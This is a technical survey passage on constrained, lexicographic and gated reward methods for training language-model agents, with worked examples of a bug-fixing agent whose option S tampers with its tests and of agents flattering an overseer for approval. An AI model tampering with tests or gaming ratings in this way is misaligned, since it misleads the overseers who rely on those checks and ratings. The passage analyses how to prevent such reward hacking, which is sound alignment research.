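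Batches of episodes also give noisy estimates of approval, and Ramirez and colleagues warn that this makes the multiplier fluctuate instead of settling. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies constrained training to models that handle images and text, uses several measures to limit this. It tracks a moving average of the measured cost, which smooths the noise but adds some delay. It updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps the multiplier positive. It also divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ, so that policy updates don't grow with the multiplier. Such measures are not always enough, and the Lagrangian version collapsed in one GRPO experiment, which is discussed with gated rewards.

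### Damping the multiplier

Engineers have long used proportional-integral (PI) control to stop thermostats and motors from overshooting. Applied to the multiplier, it adds a term for how fast the violation is changing. Write eₜ = c − Âₜ for the shortfall at update t. The new rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + ηeₜ + κ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁))

where κ sets the amount of damping. Suppose approval rises from 0.40 to 0.70 between two updates, with a threshold of 0.80. The shortfall drops from 0.40 to 0.10. The plain rule still raises the multiplier, by 0.10η. With κ = η, the damped rule lowers it by 0.20η, because approval is on course to pass the threshold.

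Ramirez and colleagues tested PI control on the problem of minimising cos x while keeping sin x below a limit. On this problem, no fixed coefficient gives a point between the two ends, and the plain multiplier update does not converge. With enough damping, PI control found the right answer at every limit they tried from 0.1 to 0.8, though it adds one more setting to choose.

Li, Ju and Shroff use a closely related method, optimistic primal-dual updates. The multiplier update replaces the latest shortfall with the forecast 2eₜ − eₜ₋₁, which gives the damped rule with κ = η. The full version updates the policy and the multiplier, each using a prediction of the other's next value. For a policy that can take any probabilities and has a KL penalty, Li and colleagues prove that the last policy, not just the average, then approaches the solution, with the error shrinking by a constant factor per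 step. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy ends up near the solution, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to be helpful subject to a limit on harm. The optimistic version met the limit with competitive helpfulness, while the standard version became less safe by the end of training. However, they deliberately chose large step sizes that would destabilise the standard method. The experiment therefore shows that optimistic updates work better when step sizes are badly chosen, but not whether they beat a standard multiplier when step sizes are well chosen.

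Neither remedy changes what counts as a solution. With a constraint on average approval and no KL penalty, a perfectly damped agent in the four-option example would settle on a policy that tampers with the tests 27% of the time.

### Constrained training for chat models

Most evidence on Lagrangian training of language models comes from chat, where the constraint is usually on harm. A harm score resembles approval because a person or model assigns it by reading the response, not by observing its effects. The main reward is usually a helpfulness score, which is also a judgement, so these experiments test the Lagrangian method more directly than they test approval against observed outcomes.

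The best-known early example is *Safe RLHF* by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), who asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each response safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons. The safety labels gave the cost scale a meaningful zero, with harmful responses above it and harmless ones below. The crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when they judged the two qualities separately (69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety) than when they gave one overall preference (61.65%).

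Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most zero. They judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and added an adjustable margin.

Safe RLHF trained Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, in three rounds. The share of responses that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model much more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the Lagrange multiplier, because each round also brought new ratings, and from the second round onwards researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

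The comparison with fixed weights is more informative. Dai and colleagues trained models with seven weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still produced less improvement than the moving multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. This is evidence for the multiplier, although they tried no weight between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The experiment covered only single-turn conversations, so it provides little evidence about hacks that an agent spreads over several steps.

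### Finding the threshold

Dai and colleagues could use zero as the threshold because their labels defined what zero meant. Moskovitz and colleagues had a harder case, with two automatic scores that were each useful up to a point and misleading beyond it. They trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for human judgement, they averaged several other measures of text quality and variety.

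When they trained on either score alone, the stand-in rose and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point. To find the best pair of thresholds, they recorded both scores and the stand-in throughout these runs, fitted a smooth surface to the results and took its highest point. This pair differed from the two separate proxy points because the scores are correlated and raising one affects the other. This method requires several full training runs, so they also developed a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run, using occasional checks against the stand-in.

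The proxy points then served as thresholds in several versions of the constrained problem. One required each score to reach its proxy point while keeping the model as close as possible to its starting version. Another required each score to equal its proxy point, which allows the multiplier to become negative and push a score back down. Moskovitz and colleagues report that constraining the scores improved evaluation results. For approval, this would mean setting a ceiling as well as a floor, because very high ratings may come from flattering the overseer.

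Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, retested this approach on a 7-billion-parameter model. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and three smaller models trained on its labels provided the imperfect scores. The constraint held each imperfect score near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing, so the same imperfect score corresponded to different levels of real quality at different times. They also observed instability, which they attribute to the Lagrangian method itself.

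This is partly because the policy can drift into unfamiliar text while its score stays the same. The small model's preferences matched the gold model's 75.91% of the time when responses contained only word choices that were plausible given the small model's training data. For other responses they matched 58.10% of the time, not far above chance. An overseer's ratings could fail in the same way. A threshold of 0.80 holds the rating at that level, but the agent may find new kinds of behaviour that receive the rating without deserving it.

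### Requiring every response to pass

*The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a study from Meta, drops both the constraint on an average and the Lagrange multiplier. It requires every response to satisfy a set of judges with probability 1. Some judges are simple programs that check a mathematical answer or run code against tests. Others are language models that check for unsafe content, false claims or needless refusals.

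In one of the three training methods used by Xu and colleagues, a response that passes every relevant judge earns a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that it is better than a baseline response. A response that fails any judge earns zero. This has the form of a gated reward, with no multiplier that could oscillate. Another method discards failing responses and trains on the best of those that remain. Xu and colleagues say they avoided multipliers because of the tuning multipliers require.

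They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on five kinds of task, including chat, mathematics and coding. The baseline was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method, using one reward model for everything and no judges. On two sets of programming problems given without worked examples, the PPO model solved 0.2% and 0.6%, down from 51% and 15% before training. The model trained with judges solved 63% and 76%. When the prompts included four worked examples, the PPO model solved 62% and 66%, so it could still program. It had learned to answer in a way that the reward model scored highly but that failed the tests.

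PPO differs from Meta's method in more than the judges, but Xu and colleagues also reran Meta's method without the judges. Its coding scores without examples collapsed after about 180 steps, much as PPO's had. This is good evidence that the judges prevented the hack, but it doesn't show that a constraint works better than a weighted sum of the same signals, because no run added the judges' verdicts to the reward with a fixed weight.

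In the coding tasks, the roles are also the reverse of those in the bug-fixing example, with the tests as the constraint and a model's opinion of the response as the objective. Safety results with the judges were mixed. The version that did best at coding gave unsafe answers to 5% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 3% for PPO, but it wrongly refused only 4% of harmless requests, compared with 12%.

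### Testing the constraint on held-out data

A model that meets a threshold on its training episodes can still miss it on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) deals with this by splitting the data in two. Training on the first part produces a candidate model. A safety test then uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's average harmfulness that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

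Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, shows how much data this takes. With 1,000 held-out episodes and ratings between 0 and 1, the 95% lower bound on average approval is about 0.039 below the measured average. An agent with a measured average of 0.83 therefore has a lower bound of about 0.791 and fails a threshold of 0.80. With 10,000 episodes, the gap shrinks to about 0.012, and an agent with the same measured average passes.

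This solves the problem of the unlucky last checkpoint, since a checkpoint that tampers every time would almost certainly fail. But an agent that uses Q in 80% of episodes and S in the other 20% has an average approval of 0.84 and would typically pass with 1,000 held-out episodes. The guarantee also assumes that the held-out episodes resemble those the agent will encounter in use.

### Setting the multiplier after training

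*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the multiplier when it answers. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc, where r is a helpfulness score and c is now a harm score.

They find λ using a small set of prompts and sample responses. Their objective includes a KL penalty, so each λ has one best policy, and they prove that this policy's average cost never rises as λ increases. A binary search can therefore find the smallest λ that meets the limit by raising λ when the cost is too high and lowering it when the cost is below the limit. The search finishes before anyone uses the system, and neither the model nor λ changes afterwards, so they can't oscillate.

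For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the limit on average cost, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than the limit required. On 1,024 test prompts, scored by separate reward and cost models, the method was more helpful than SafeDPO, which trains directly on preference data, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, with its multiplier active during training, still achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods.

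A second evaluation, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, showed little difference between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that the judge's ratings did not separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. That is plausible, but it also means the benefit of the calibrated multiplier is clear only with scoring models similar to those used to choose it.

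The guarantee covers only average cost, and it holds only when the system compares complete responses. If the system steers the model word by word, the multiplier is a reasonable guess with no guarantee. The calibrated value can also be wrong if real prompts differ from the calibration set, so Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling that set many times and using one of the higher resulting multipliers. They also point to a newer variant of Safe RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of costs, because average cost can stay within its limit despite rare but severe failures.

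## Approval as a strict first priority: lexicographic methods

Under strict priority, outcome reward matters only between policies that tie for the highest approval. If we write each policy as (approval, outcome reward), then (0.95, 5) beats (0.94, 1,000,000). With longer lists of scores, the first score on which two policies differ decides which ranks higher.

Skalse and colleagues turn this comparison into a procedure that narrows the set of policies in stages. For approval and outcome reward, the stages are

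Π₁ = all policies π with A(π) ≥ A* − ε

Π₂ = the policies in Π₁ with the highest O(π)

where A* is the highest approval that any policy achieves and ε is the slack. Any further objectives would narrow Π₂ in the same way. Setting ε to zero gives strict priority.

The table applies several levels of slack to the bug-fixing agent, assuming for now that it must commit to one option. Option P has an approval of 1.00 and passes two tests, Q has 0.95 and passes five, R has 0.80 and passes six, and S, which tampers with the tests, has 0.40 and passes ten.

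| Slack | Lowest approval that counts as a tie | Tied options | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | P | P |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | P, Q | Q |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | P, Q, R | R |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | P, Q, R, S | S |

Strict priority selects P, which passes three fewer tests than an alternative with 0.05 less approval. Allowing a slack of 0.20 in approval selects R, the honest repair that no weighted sum can select.

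Randomising changes this. If approval is averaged over episodes, a slack of 0.10 also admits the mixture of Q and S that was best under a threshold of 0.90. This mixture beats Q and tampers 9% of the time.

### The axiomatic case

Strict priority violates only one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, Continuity. In the bug-fixing example, Continuity would require some mixture of P and S to be exactly as good as Q, but none is. The only mixture that matches Q's approval of 0.95 uses P in eleven episodes out of twelve and S in the other, and it passes 2.67 tests on average, compared with Q's five. Every other mixture has a different approval from Q, so approval alone determines which is better.

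Lexicographic ordering still satisfies independence. Q has higher approval than R, and a 50/50 mixture of Q and P is still preferred to a 50/50 mixture of R and P. A threshold of 0.90 reversed this preference.

In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed how expected utility theory changes without the Continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues present his theorem, preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected values of a list of utilities, compared lexicographically. Ordinary expected utility is the case where the list has one entry.

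Adding any multiple of an earlier entry in the list to a later one doesn't change the ranking. For example, (A, O) and (A, O − 100A) order policies identically, because the second entry matters only when two policies have equal approval, and then the added term is equal too. The ranking therefore defines no exchange rate between approval and outcome reward, which is all that the weights in a weighted sum specify.

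Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how long the list is. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a simple condition, Safety First, under which the list has exactly two entries. Under this condition, one outcome is so bad that any lottery with any chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. Someone with such preferences compares lotteries first by the probability of avoiding the bad outcome, and then by expected utility given that it doesn't happen.

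Suppose the designer treats tampering as the bad outcome. P, Q and R never tamper, so all three tie and R wins with six tests. A policy that tampers in one episode out of a million loses to all of them. Avoiding tampering is arguably a better first priority than average approval, because the agent gains nothing by pleasing the overseer more than it needs to. But this priority relies on the overseer recognising tampering whenever it happens.

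For tasks with many steps, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic problem with discounting always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. In a constrained problem, the best policy may have to randomize, and it may depend on where the agent starts. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the best permitted policy always moves right from the left state if the agent starts there half the time, moves right with probability one third if it starts there three quarters of the time, and never moves right if it always starts there.

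When the constrained reward is the first priority, the agent stays, because staying gives 0 and moving gives −1. It stays for any mix of starting states, but in the original version of the example it earns only half as much main reward as the constrained solution.

Shakerinava and colleagues explain the difference by noting that constrained problems violate both the Independence and Continuity axioms. They also acknowledge that a lexicographic objective is appropriate only when nobody would trade one objective for the other, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

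The axiomatic case also covers only the strict order, which satisfies Independence. Adding slack violates it. A slack of 0.10 causes the same reversal as the threshold of 0.90, because mixing Q and R with P brings their approvals close enough to count as a tie.

### Thresholds and slack, one action at a time

An agent on a long task has too many possible policies to compare, so the algorithms compare actions instead. Let q₁(s, a) be the total discounted approval the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and q₂(s, a) the same for outcome reward. With a single objective, the Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. An algorithm can start from guesses and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. Lexicographic algorithms do this for each objective in turn, with a shrinking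 set of permitted actions.

The approach goes back to Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari's *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998). Their running example is Leibniz's ass, which stands between two plates of food. If it walks to one, a thief may take the other, so it stays put and starves. They propose a compromise in which the animal loses as few plates as possible while eating enough to live.

To express this as a priority order, they cap the value of eating at the amount needed for survival. All policies that keep the animal alive then tie, and the number of stolen plates decides between them. The cap is essential because lower criteria are useful only if the main problem has several optimal solutions. The algorithm learns the capped q₁, keeps the actions with the highest q₁ in each state, and learns q₂ assuming the agent will use only those actions from then on.

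Gabor and his co-authors tested a lexicographic learner on tic-tac-toe, with the result of the game as the first priority and its length as the second. This learner avoided losing in 85% to 100% of the final positions it could reach, depending on the opponent, compared with 73% to 76% for a learner trained only on results. They attribute the gap to exploration, because the score for length happened to make untried moves look attractive. When they gave the results-only learner a standard way of exploring, it did about as well. The experiment shows that the method works, but not that the ordering itself improved play.

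Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, replaced the cap with slack. They considered a strict order too rigid because it rules out even a large saving in cost for a minimal risk. Their planning algorithm runs as follows:

1. Apply the Bellman equation to the first objective until its values settle.
2. In each state, keep the actions whose value is within η of the best.
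3. Apply the equation to the second objective, choosing only among the kept actions, and continue down the list.

If the designer will accept a total loss of δ on an objective, Wray and colleagues set the per-action slack η to (1 − γ)δ. In the worst case the agent gives up η at every step, and the discounted losses add up to η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ. With γ = 0.99, a total slack of 1 allows a loss of 0.01 per action.

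The order of priorities can also depend on the state. Wray and colleagues planned routes on real street maps for a car that drives itself only on larger roads. The plan puts travel time first, with ten seconds of slack, when the driver is alert, and fatigue first when the driver is tired. Near Boston Common, the alert driver gets a direct route, and the tired driver gets a longer one that the car can mostly drive itself. A coding agent's designer could similarly put approval first only for steps that are hard to undo.

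Across ten cities, lexicographic planning took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum. Wray and colleagues also prove that there are some lexicographic policies that no set of weights can reproduce. However, their example reverses the order of the objectives between states, so one part of the problem needs a weight of one third on the first objective and another needs two thirds. With a fixed order and finitely many policies, a large enough weight on the first-priority objective reproduces strict priority.

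Planners still use the same layered filtering. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies it to route problems in which one cost is the highest value reached during the journey and another is a sum over the whole journey.

### Learning the order by trial and error

Wray's planner requires the probability of every transition, which nobody knows for a coding agent. Skalse and colleagues developed two kinds of algorithm that learn from experience instead.

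The value-based method keeps a separate estimate of q for each reward. It filters actions as above, with a tolerance τ, and picks at random among those that pass every filter. τ must be positive because learned estimates of equal values almost never agree exactly. Skalse and colleagues prove that the method finds a lexicographically optimal policy in a finite problem if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and τ is smaller than the smallest gap between action values. (This must mean the gap between unequal values, since an exact tie would otherwise leave no valid τ.) The gap is usually impossible to know in advance. For any other τ, they prove that the eventual loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), which matches the sum used to derive Wray's η.

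Policy-gradient lexicographic methods adjust the policy directly, as GRPO does. They first raise approval until it levels off at a value k, then maximise outcome reward while using a Lagrange multiplier to keep approval at or above k − τ. In practice both stages run together, with the second learning more slowly, and τ shrinks towards zero. The main difference from the constrained training of the previous section is that the threshold is based on the approval level the agent reaches during training.

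Skalse and colleagues regard this as the main advantage. A designer may want a policy that is as safe as possible without knowing how safe a policy can be.

They compared three lexicographic agents, one value-based and two policy-gradient, with three constrained methods on small simulated tasks, running each method ten times per task. The lexicographic agents had to minimise a safety cost first and maximise reward second.

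| Task | Safety cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Leaving a safe region | All lexicographic versions became quite safe. The value-based one earned the most reward of the safer methods, and the policy-gradient ones earned less because they cut cost further. |
| Cross a grid to a goal, with occasional random pushes | Entering unsafe squares | The value-based version was the safest method and earned no reward. The policy-gradient versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods. |
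| Drive through a busy junction | Collisions | Every method had about as many collisions as an agent acting at random. The lexicographic agents still learned to earn more reward. |

One would expect the grid result from taking the order literally. If random pushes make every route slightly risky, the safest policy may be to stay away from the goal, and no amount of reward can change that.

Skalse and colleagues describe the junction result as failing gracefully, because the agents improved on the second objective when the first was too hard. That description seems generous for a safety requirement, since the priority order should prevent an agent that can't learn to avoid collisions from getting better at reaching its destination anyway. With a fixed limit and a Lagrange multiplier, the designer would at least have been able to see the problem from the multiplier's continued growth. Skalse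 and colleagues also say that their algorithms guarantee a safe policy only at the end of training, not safe behaviour during it.

### Why an agent can miss the goal

The value-based methods have a deeper problem once the slack is large enough to matter. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) demonstrates it in a three-by-three maze. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row and the goal is in the middle of the top row, with a bad tile between them. The first objective is to reach the goal, which earns 1, and the second is to avoid bad tiles. Going straight takes two moves, and the detour along the right-hand side takes four. A sensible agent would take the detour because it reaches the goal and avoids the bad tile.

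With γ = 0.9, going straight from the start has a value of 0.9 on the first objective, and the first step of the detour has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The agent can therefore take the detour only if the slack is at least 0.171. In the top right corner, next to the goal, moving left has a value of 1. Walking into the wall has a value of 0.9, because the agent stays where it is and could still move left on the next step. The loss of 0.1 is within the slack, and neither action touches a bad tile, so the agent is free to walk into the wall, and it faces the same choice again on the next step. Tercan and Prabhu show that a slack can permit the detour and rule out the wall only if γ is below about 0.62, far lower than the values people normally use.

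The Bellman equation fails here because it calculates each action's value as if the agent will act optimally afterwards. The wall has a value of 0.9 only if the agent then walks to the goal. An agent with slack need not do that, so the value describes a policy it isn't following. The agent also has no record of how much slack it has used, because the state includes only its position.

Wray's smaller per-action slack does not solve the problem. Permitting a loss of 0.171 in one action takes a total slack of 0.171/(1 − 0.9) = 1.71, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal, so an agent that never reaches it would still satisfy the guarantee. Capping the first objective at 1 does not help either, because only the final move reaches the cap. Everywhere else, the agent follows the first objective alone and walks over the bad tile. Without discounting, every action that keeps the goal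 reachable has a value of 1, so the agent has no reason to hurry and may never reach the goal.

In another maze, four rows of bad tiles lie between start and goal, with severe penalties in the first and last rows and mild ones in the middle two. Avoiding any row takes two extra moves. A natural policy would go around the severe rows and through the mild ones, but a uniform slack can't produce it. Because of discounting, a detour near the goal reduces value more than one further away, so any slack that allows the last detour allows them all.

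These methods can succeed when the second objective gives the agent an incentive to finish, as it may for a bug-fixing agent whose outcome reward arrives only when it submits a patch. But the agent could still use its slack repeatedly. If it may fall 0.02 short of the best available approval at each of 50 steps, the total shortfall could reach 1 point.

### Protecting approval with projected gradients

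Tercan and Prabhu propose using gradients instead of action values. The approval gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises approval fastest, and the outcome gradient is the equivalent for outcome reward. Their algorithm follows the approval gradient alone until approval reaches a threshold. It then checks the angle between the two gradients before following the outcome gradient.

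If the angle between the outcome and approval gradients is above 90°, a step towards better outcomes would lower approval. The algorithm then replaces the outcome gradient with the nearest direction inside a cone around the approval gradient. A limit of 90° would be enough for infinitely small steps, but on a curved surface a real step at 90° to the approval gradient can lower approval. The algorithm therefore narrows the cone by a margin Δ. With Δ = 2°, it replaces an outcome gradient at 120° with a direction at 88°. If several higher-priority objectives leave no acceptable direction, training stops.

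An optional rule relaxes this when approval is far enough above its threshold that the agent can lose some without falling below it. Tercan and Prabhu prove that, for smooth, concave objectives and small enough steps, the basic version never lowers an objective that has already reached its threshold.

They tested the method with REINFORCE, a simple and noisy policy-gradient algorithm. When the first objective was to avoid bad tiles and the second was to finish quickly, seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When the first objective was to reach the goal, the case where the value-based methods fail, four of ten runs did. On a harder benchmark with six objectives, the method worked only for suitable values of Δ, while both the value-based method and a projection with Δ = 0 failed. The results show that the method can work in principle, but it failed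 in six of ten runs when reaching the goal came first, so it is not yet dependable on mazes, let alone on language models.

### Five objectives joined by weights

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies a priority order to corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. The agent's five objectives, in order of priority, are deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Deference means waiting for a person's permission before acting. This is close to approval as this report uses the term, but the agent is rewarded for asking, not for the rating the person would give.

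Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the agent maximises

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

where the weights fall from α₁ to α₅. This is a weighted sum. The priority comes from gaps between the weights, of which Nayebi requires three:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|

Here B is the largest absolute value of the task reward, and |c|, between 0 and 1, is the size of a penalty for irreversible effects. The last condition ensures that the penalty outweighs the largest possible difference in task reward, 2B. With B = 1 and |c| = 0.1, the weights 40, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions.

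This is the large-weight bound from the discussion of weighted sums, worked out for particular objectives, and it has the same weakness. If irreversible effects can be of any size, some carry a penalty much smaller than |c|, and a large enough task reward can still outweigh that penalty.

For a single decision with exact objectives, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for permission, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects. For learned objectives, he bounds the probability of failure by

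(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × modelling error)

where each Δ is a margin by which the weights exceed one of the three conditions. Larger margins seem to make the agent safer, but the modelling error is the error in the whole weighted sum, so larger weights magnify it. With the weights above, the margins are 13, 21 and 0.1, and the first bracket is about 10. If the estimate of each objective is off by just 0.01, the error in the sum can reach 1.14, and the bound comes to about 46. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing.

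The version for many decisions is stricter still, requiring every margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The third margin is always smaller than α₄, while the sum is always larger than 4α₄, because α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. A reward two steps away then counts for little more than 1% of its value at most. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between weights as γ approaches 1, but that can't satisfy the condition because the required margin grows with the weights.

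The bound also worsens quickly with the number of decisions. At γ = 0.1, it multiplies the error by more than a billion over ten rounds. The single-decision theorem still holds, but the framework doesn't yet provide a useful guarantee for an agent that plans ahead.

Keeping the objectives separate lets a developer test the estimate of truthfulness without changing the others. Nayebi presents accurate estimation of the five objectives as the main unsolved problem. He lists setting the gaps automatically as future work, so for now someone has to choose the weights.

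### When approval never ties

The most serious objection to strict priority is that outcome reward may never affect the choice of policy. If approval can take any value between 0 and 1, two different policies will almost never have exactly the same approval. The agent then maximises approval alone, as it would without the tests.

Noise makes this worse, because policies with equal approval will appear to differ. Suppose two policies both have a true approval of 0.95, but one passes five tests and the other passes nine. The designer estimates each approval from 100 episodes, in which ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.014. Strict priority picks whichever policy happened to get higher ratings, so half the time it picks the one that passes fewer tests. Running more episodes shrinks the error but doesn't make the estimates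 equal, so the choice still depends on noise.

With a slack of 0.04, the better policy loses only if its measured approval is more than 0.04 below the other's, which happens about 0.2% of the time. But the slack has to be large compared with the noise. If training compares single episodes instead of averages over 100, the same protection requires a slack of 0.40, and a repair rated 0.60 would then count as equal to one rated 1.00.

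*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a pipeline for training agents to follow norms and gives a small example of slack applied to single actions. The best available value on the first objective is 0 and the slack is 0.3, so every action with a value of at least −0.3 remains eligible. Two actions meet this threshold, and the agent chooses between them using the second objective.

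The other remedy is to use coarse grades. If the overseer can only accept or reject a repair, and accepts anything it would have rated 0.75 or more, then P, Q and R all tie and the agent chooses R. Skalse and colleagues point out that rounding, such as storing action values at low precision, can itself serve as the tolerance. But rounding creates arbitrary cutoffs. In this example, a repair that would have been rated 0.76 ties with one at 1.00 but beats one at 0.74.

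Averaging grades across episodes can also eliminate the ties that let test results count. If the overseer accepts one agent's repairs 97.1% of the time and another's 97.3%, strict priority on average grades would again favor the second agent regardless of test results. The same applies to the probability of safety in Shakerinava and colleagues' version. To preserve ties, training has to compare the grades of individual episodes or treat small differences in acceptance rates as equal, which reintroduces slack.

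*EvoIdeator* (2026) describes its coarse reward scheme as lexicographic, but the formula can reward a model for failing primary checks. The paper trains a model to generate scientific ideas and judges each idea pass or fail on five primary checklist items, such as feasibility and method, and four secondary ones. The reward is the number of primary items passed if that number is at least four, and the total number of items passed otherwise. An idea that passes all nine items therefore earns 5, while one that fails two primary items and passes everything else earns 7.

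### Slack as a threshold

Once slack is large enough to matter, strict priority has become a constraint. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) writes the strict two-objective problem as optimising the second objective among the solutions that are optimal for the first. In the terms used here, that is

maximise O(π) subject to A(π) ≥ A*

A slack of ε changes the right-hand side to A* − ε. In the bug-fixing example, where A* is 1.00, a slack of 0.10 is equivalent to a threshold of 0.90, so both allow the same mixtures of honest repairs and tampering.

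A fixed threshold and a slack give different results when the best achievable approval changes. If the overseer never gives any policy more than 0.75, no policy meets a threshold of 0.90, while a slack of 0.10 lowers the floor to 0.65. The slack lets training continue, but it can also hide a problem. On a task where the best approval is only 0.50, the same slack would accept a policy rated 0.40, the rating the overseer gave to tampering, and nothing in the training run would flag it.

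A moving floor also makes the choice depend on options the agent doesn't take. With a slack of 0.16, the floor in the bug-fixing example is 0.84 and the agent chooses Q. If P became unavailable, the highest approval would be Q's 0.95 and the floor would drop to 0.79. The agent would then count R as tied with Q and choose it for its six tests, although nothing about Q or R had changed.

A designer can combine the two rules by capping approval at a fixed threshold, as Gabor and his co-authors did with food. If some policy reaches the cap, the agent maximises outcome reward among the policies that reach it, as in an ordinary constrained problem. If none does, the agent maximises approval and uses outcome reward only to break ties. Tercan and Prabhu extend this to longer lists of objectives, adding thresholds in order of importance until no policy can meet them all. The priority order then matters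 only when the thresholds conflict. If approval is the only objective above outcome reward, the order matters only when no policy can reach the approval threshold.

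## Gated rewards: credit for one signal only when the other is satisfied

A gated reward applies priority to one episode at a time. In its simplest form, an episode earns its outcome reward if its own approval reaches the threshold c, and nothing if it doesn't:

reward = O if A ≥ c, otherwise 0

With c = 0.80 in the bug-fixing example, P earns 2, Q earns 5, R earns 6 and S, which tampers with the tests, earns 0. The agent therefore learns R, the honest repair that no weighted sum can select, and the gate needs no multiplier. The mixture of Q and S that was best under a threshold on average approval now earns only 8/11 × 5, or about 3.64, because Q's surplus approval can't make up for S's shortfall.

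A gate is still weaker than a rule that every episode must pass, because an agent that fails loses only the outcome reward for that episode. Suppose a bolder repair passes all ten tests and the overseer accepts it 70% of the time. It earns 7 on average, more than R. Noisy ratings can also change the agent's choice. If noise puts half of R's ratings below 0.80, R earns only 3 on average and the agent will prefer Q.

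A smooth gate, such as A × O, avoids the sharp cutoff. It scores P at 2, Q at 4.75, R at 4.80 and S at 4, so R still wins narrowly. But a smooth gate lets a high outcome make up for some disapproval, so S would win if the overseer rated it above 0.48.

### Why a sum drifts towards the easier signal

Li and colleagues make the most detailed case for gating in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They call the more important signal primary and the other auxiliary, and each is either 0 or 1. Their model covers a single prompt, where the policy chooses among three actions, one of which never earns any reward. The table gives the probability of each result for the other two.

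| Result | Auxiliary-favouring action | Primary-favouring action |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | η | η |
| Auxiliary only | 1 − η | 0 |
| Primary only | 0 | (1 − η)ρ |
| Neither | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Here η is the chance of satisfying both signals, and ρ is the chance that the primary-favouring action succeeds at the main task in the remaining cases. The auxiliary-favouring action always earns the auxiliary signal. This is common in training, since a model can always write a short answer but not always a correct one.

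Now suppose the reward treats the two signals alike, as an equal sum does. Either signal alone earns 1, neither earns 0, and both earn at least 1. The auxiliary-favouring action then earns more on average, by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's expected updates then push the probability of the auxiliary-favouring action towards 1, even if the policy initially prefers the other action.

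In one of their calculations, η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9, and the policy starts with a 45% chance of choosing the primary-favouring action and a 5% chance of choosing the auxiliary-favouring one. Training first raises the probability of the primary-favouring action, then lowers it. After about 10,000 updates, the policy chooses the auxiliary-favouring action 99% of the time. That action satisfies the primary signal 10% of the time, compared with 91% for the primary-favouring action.

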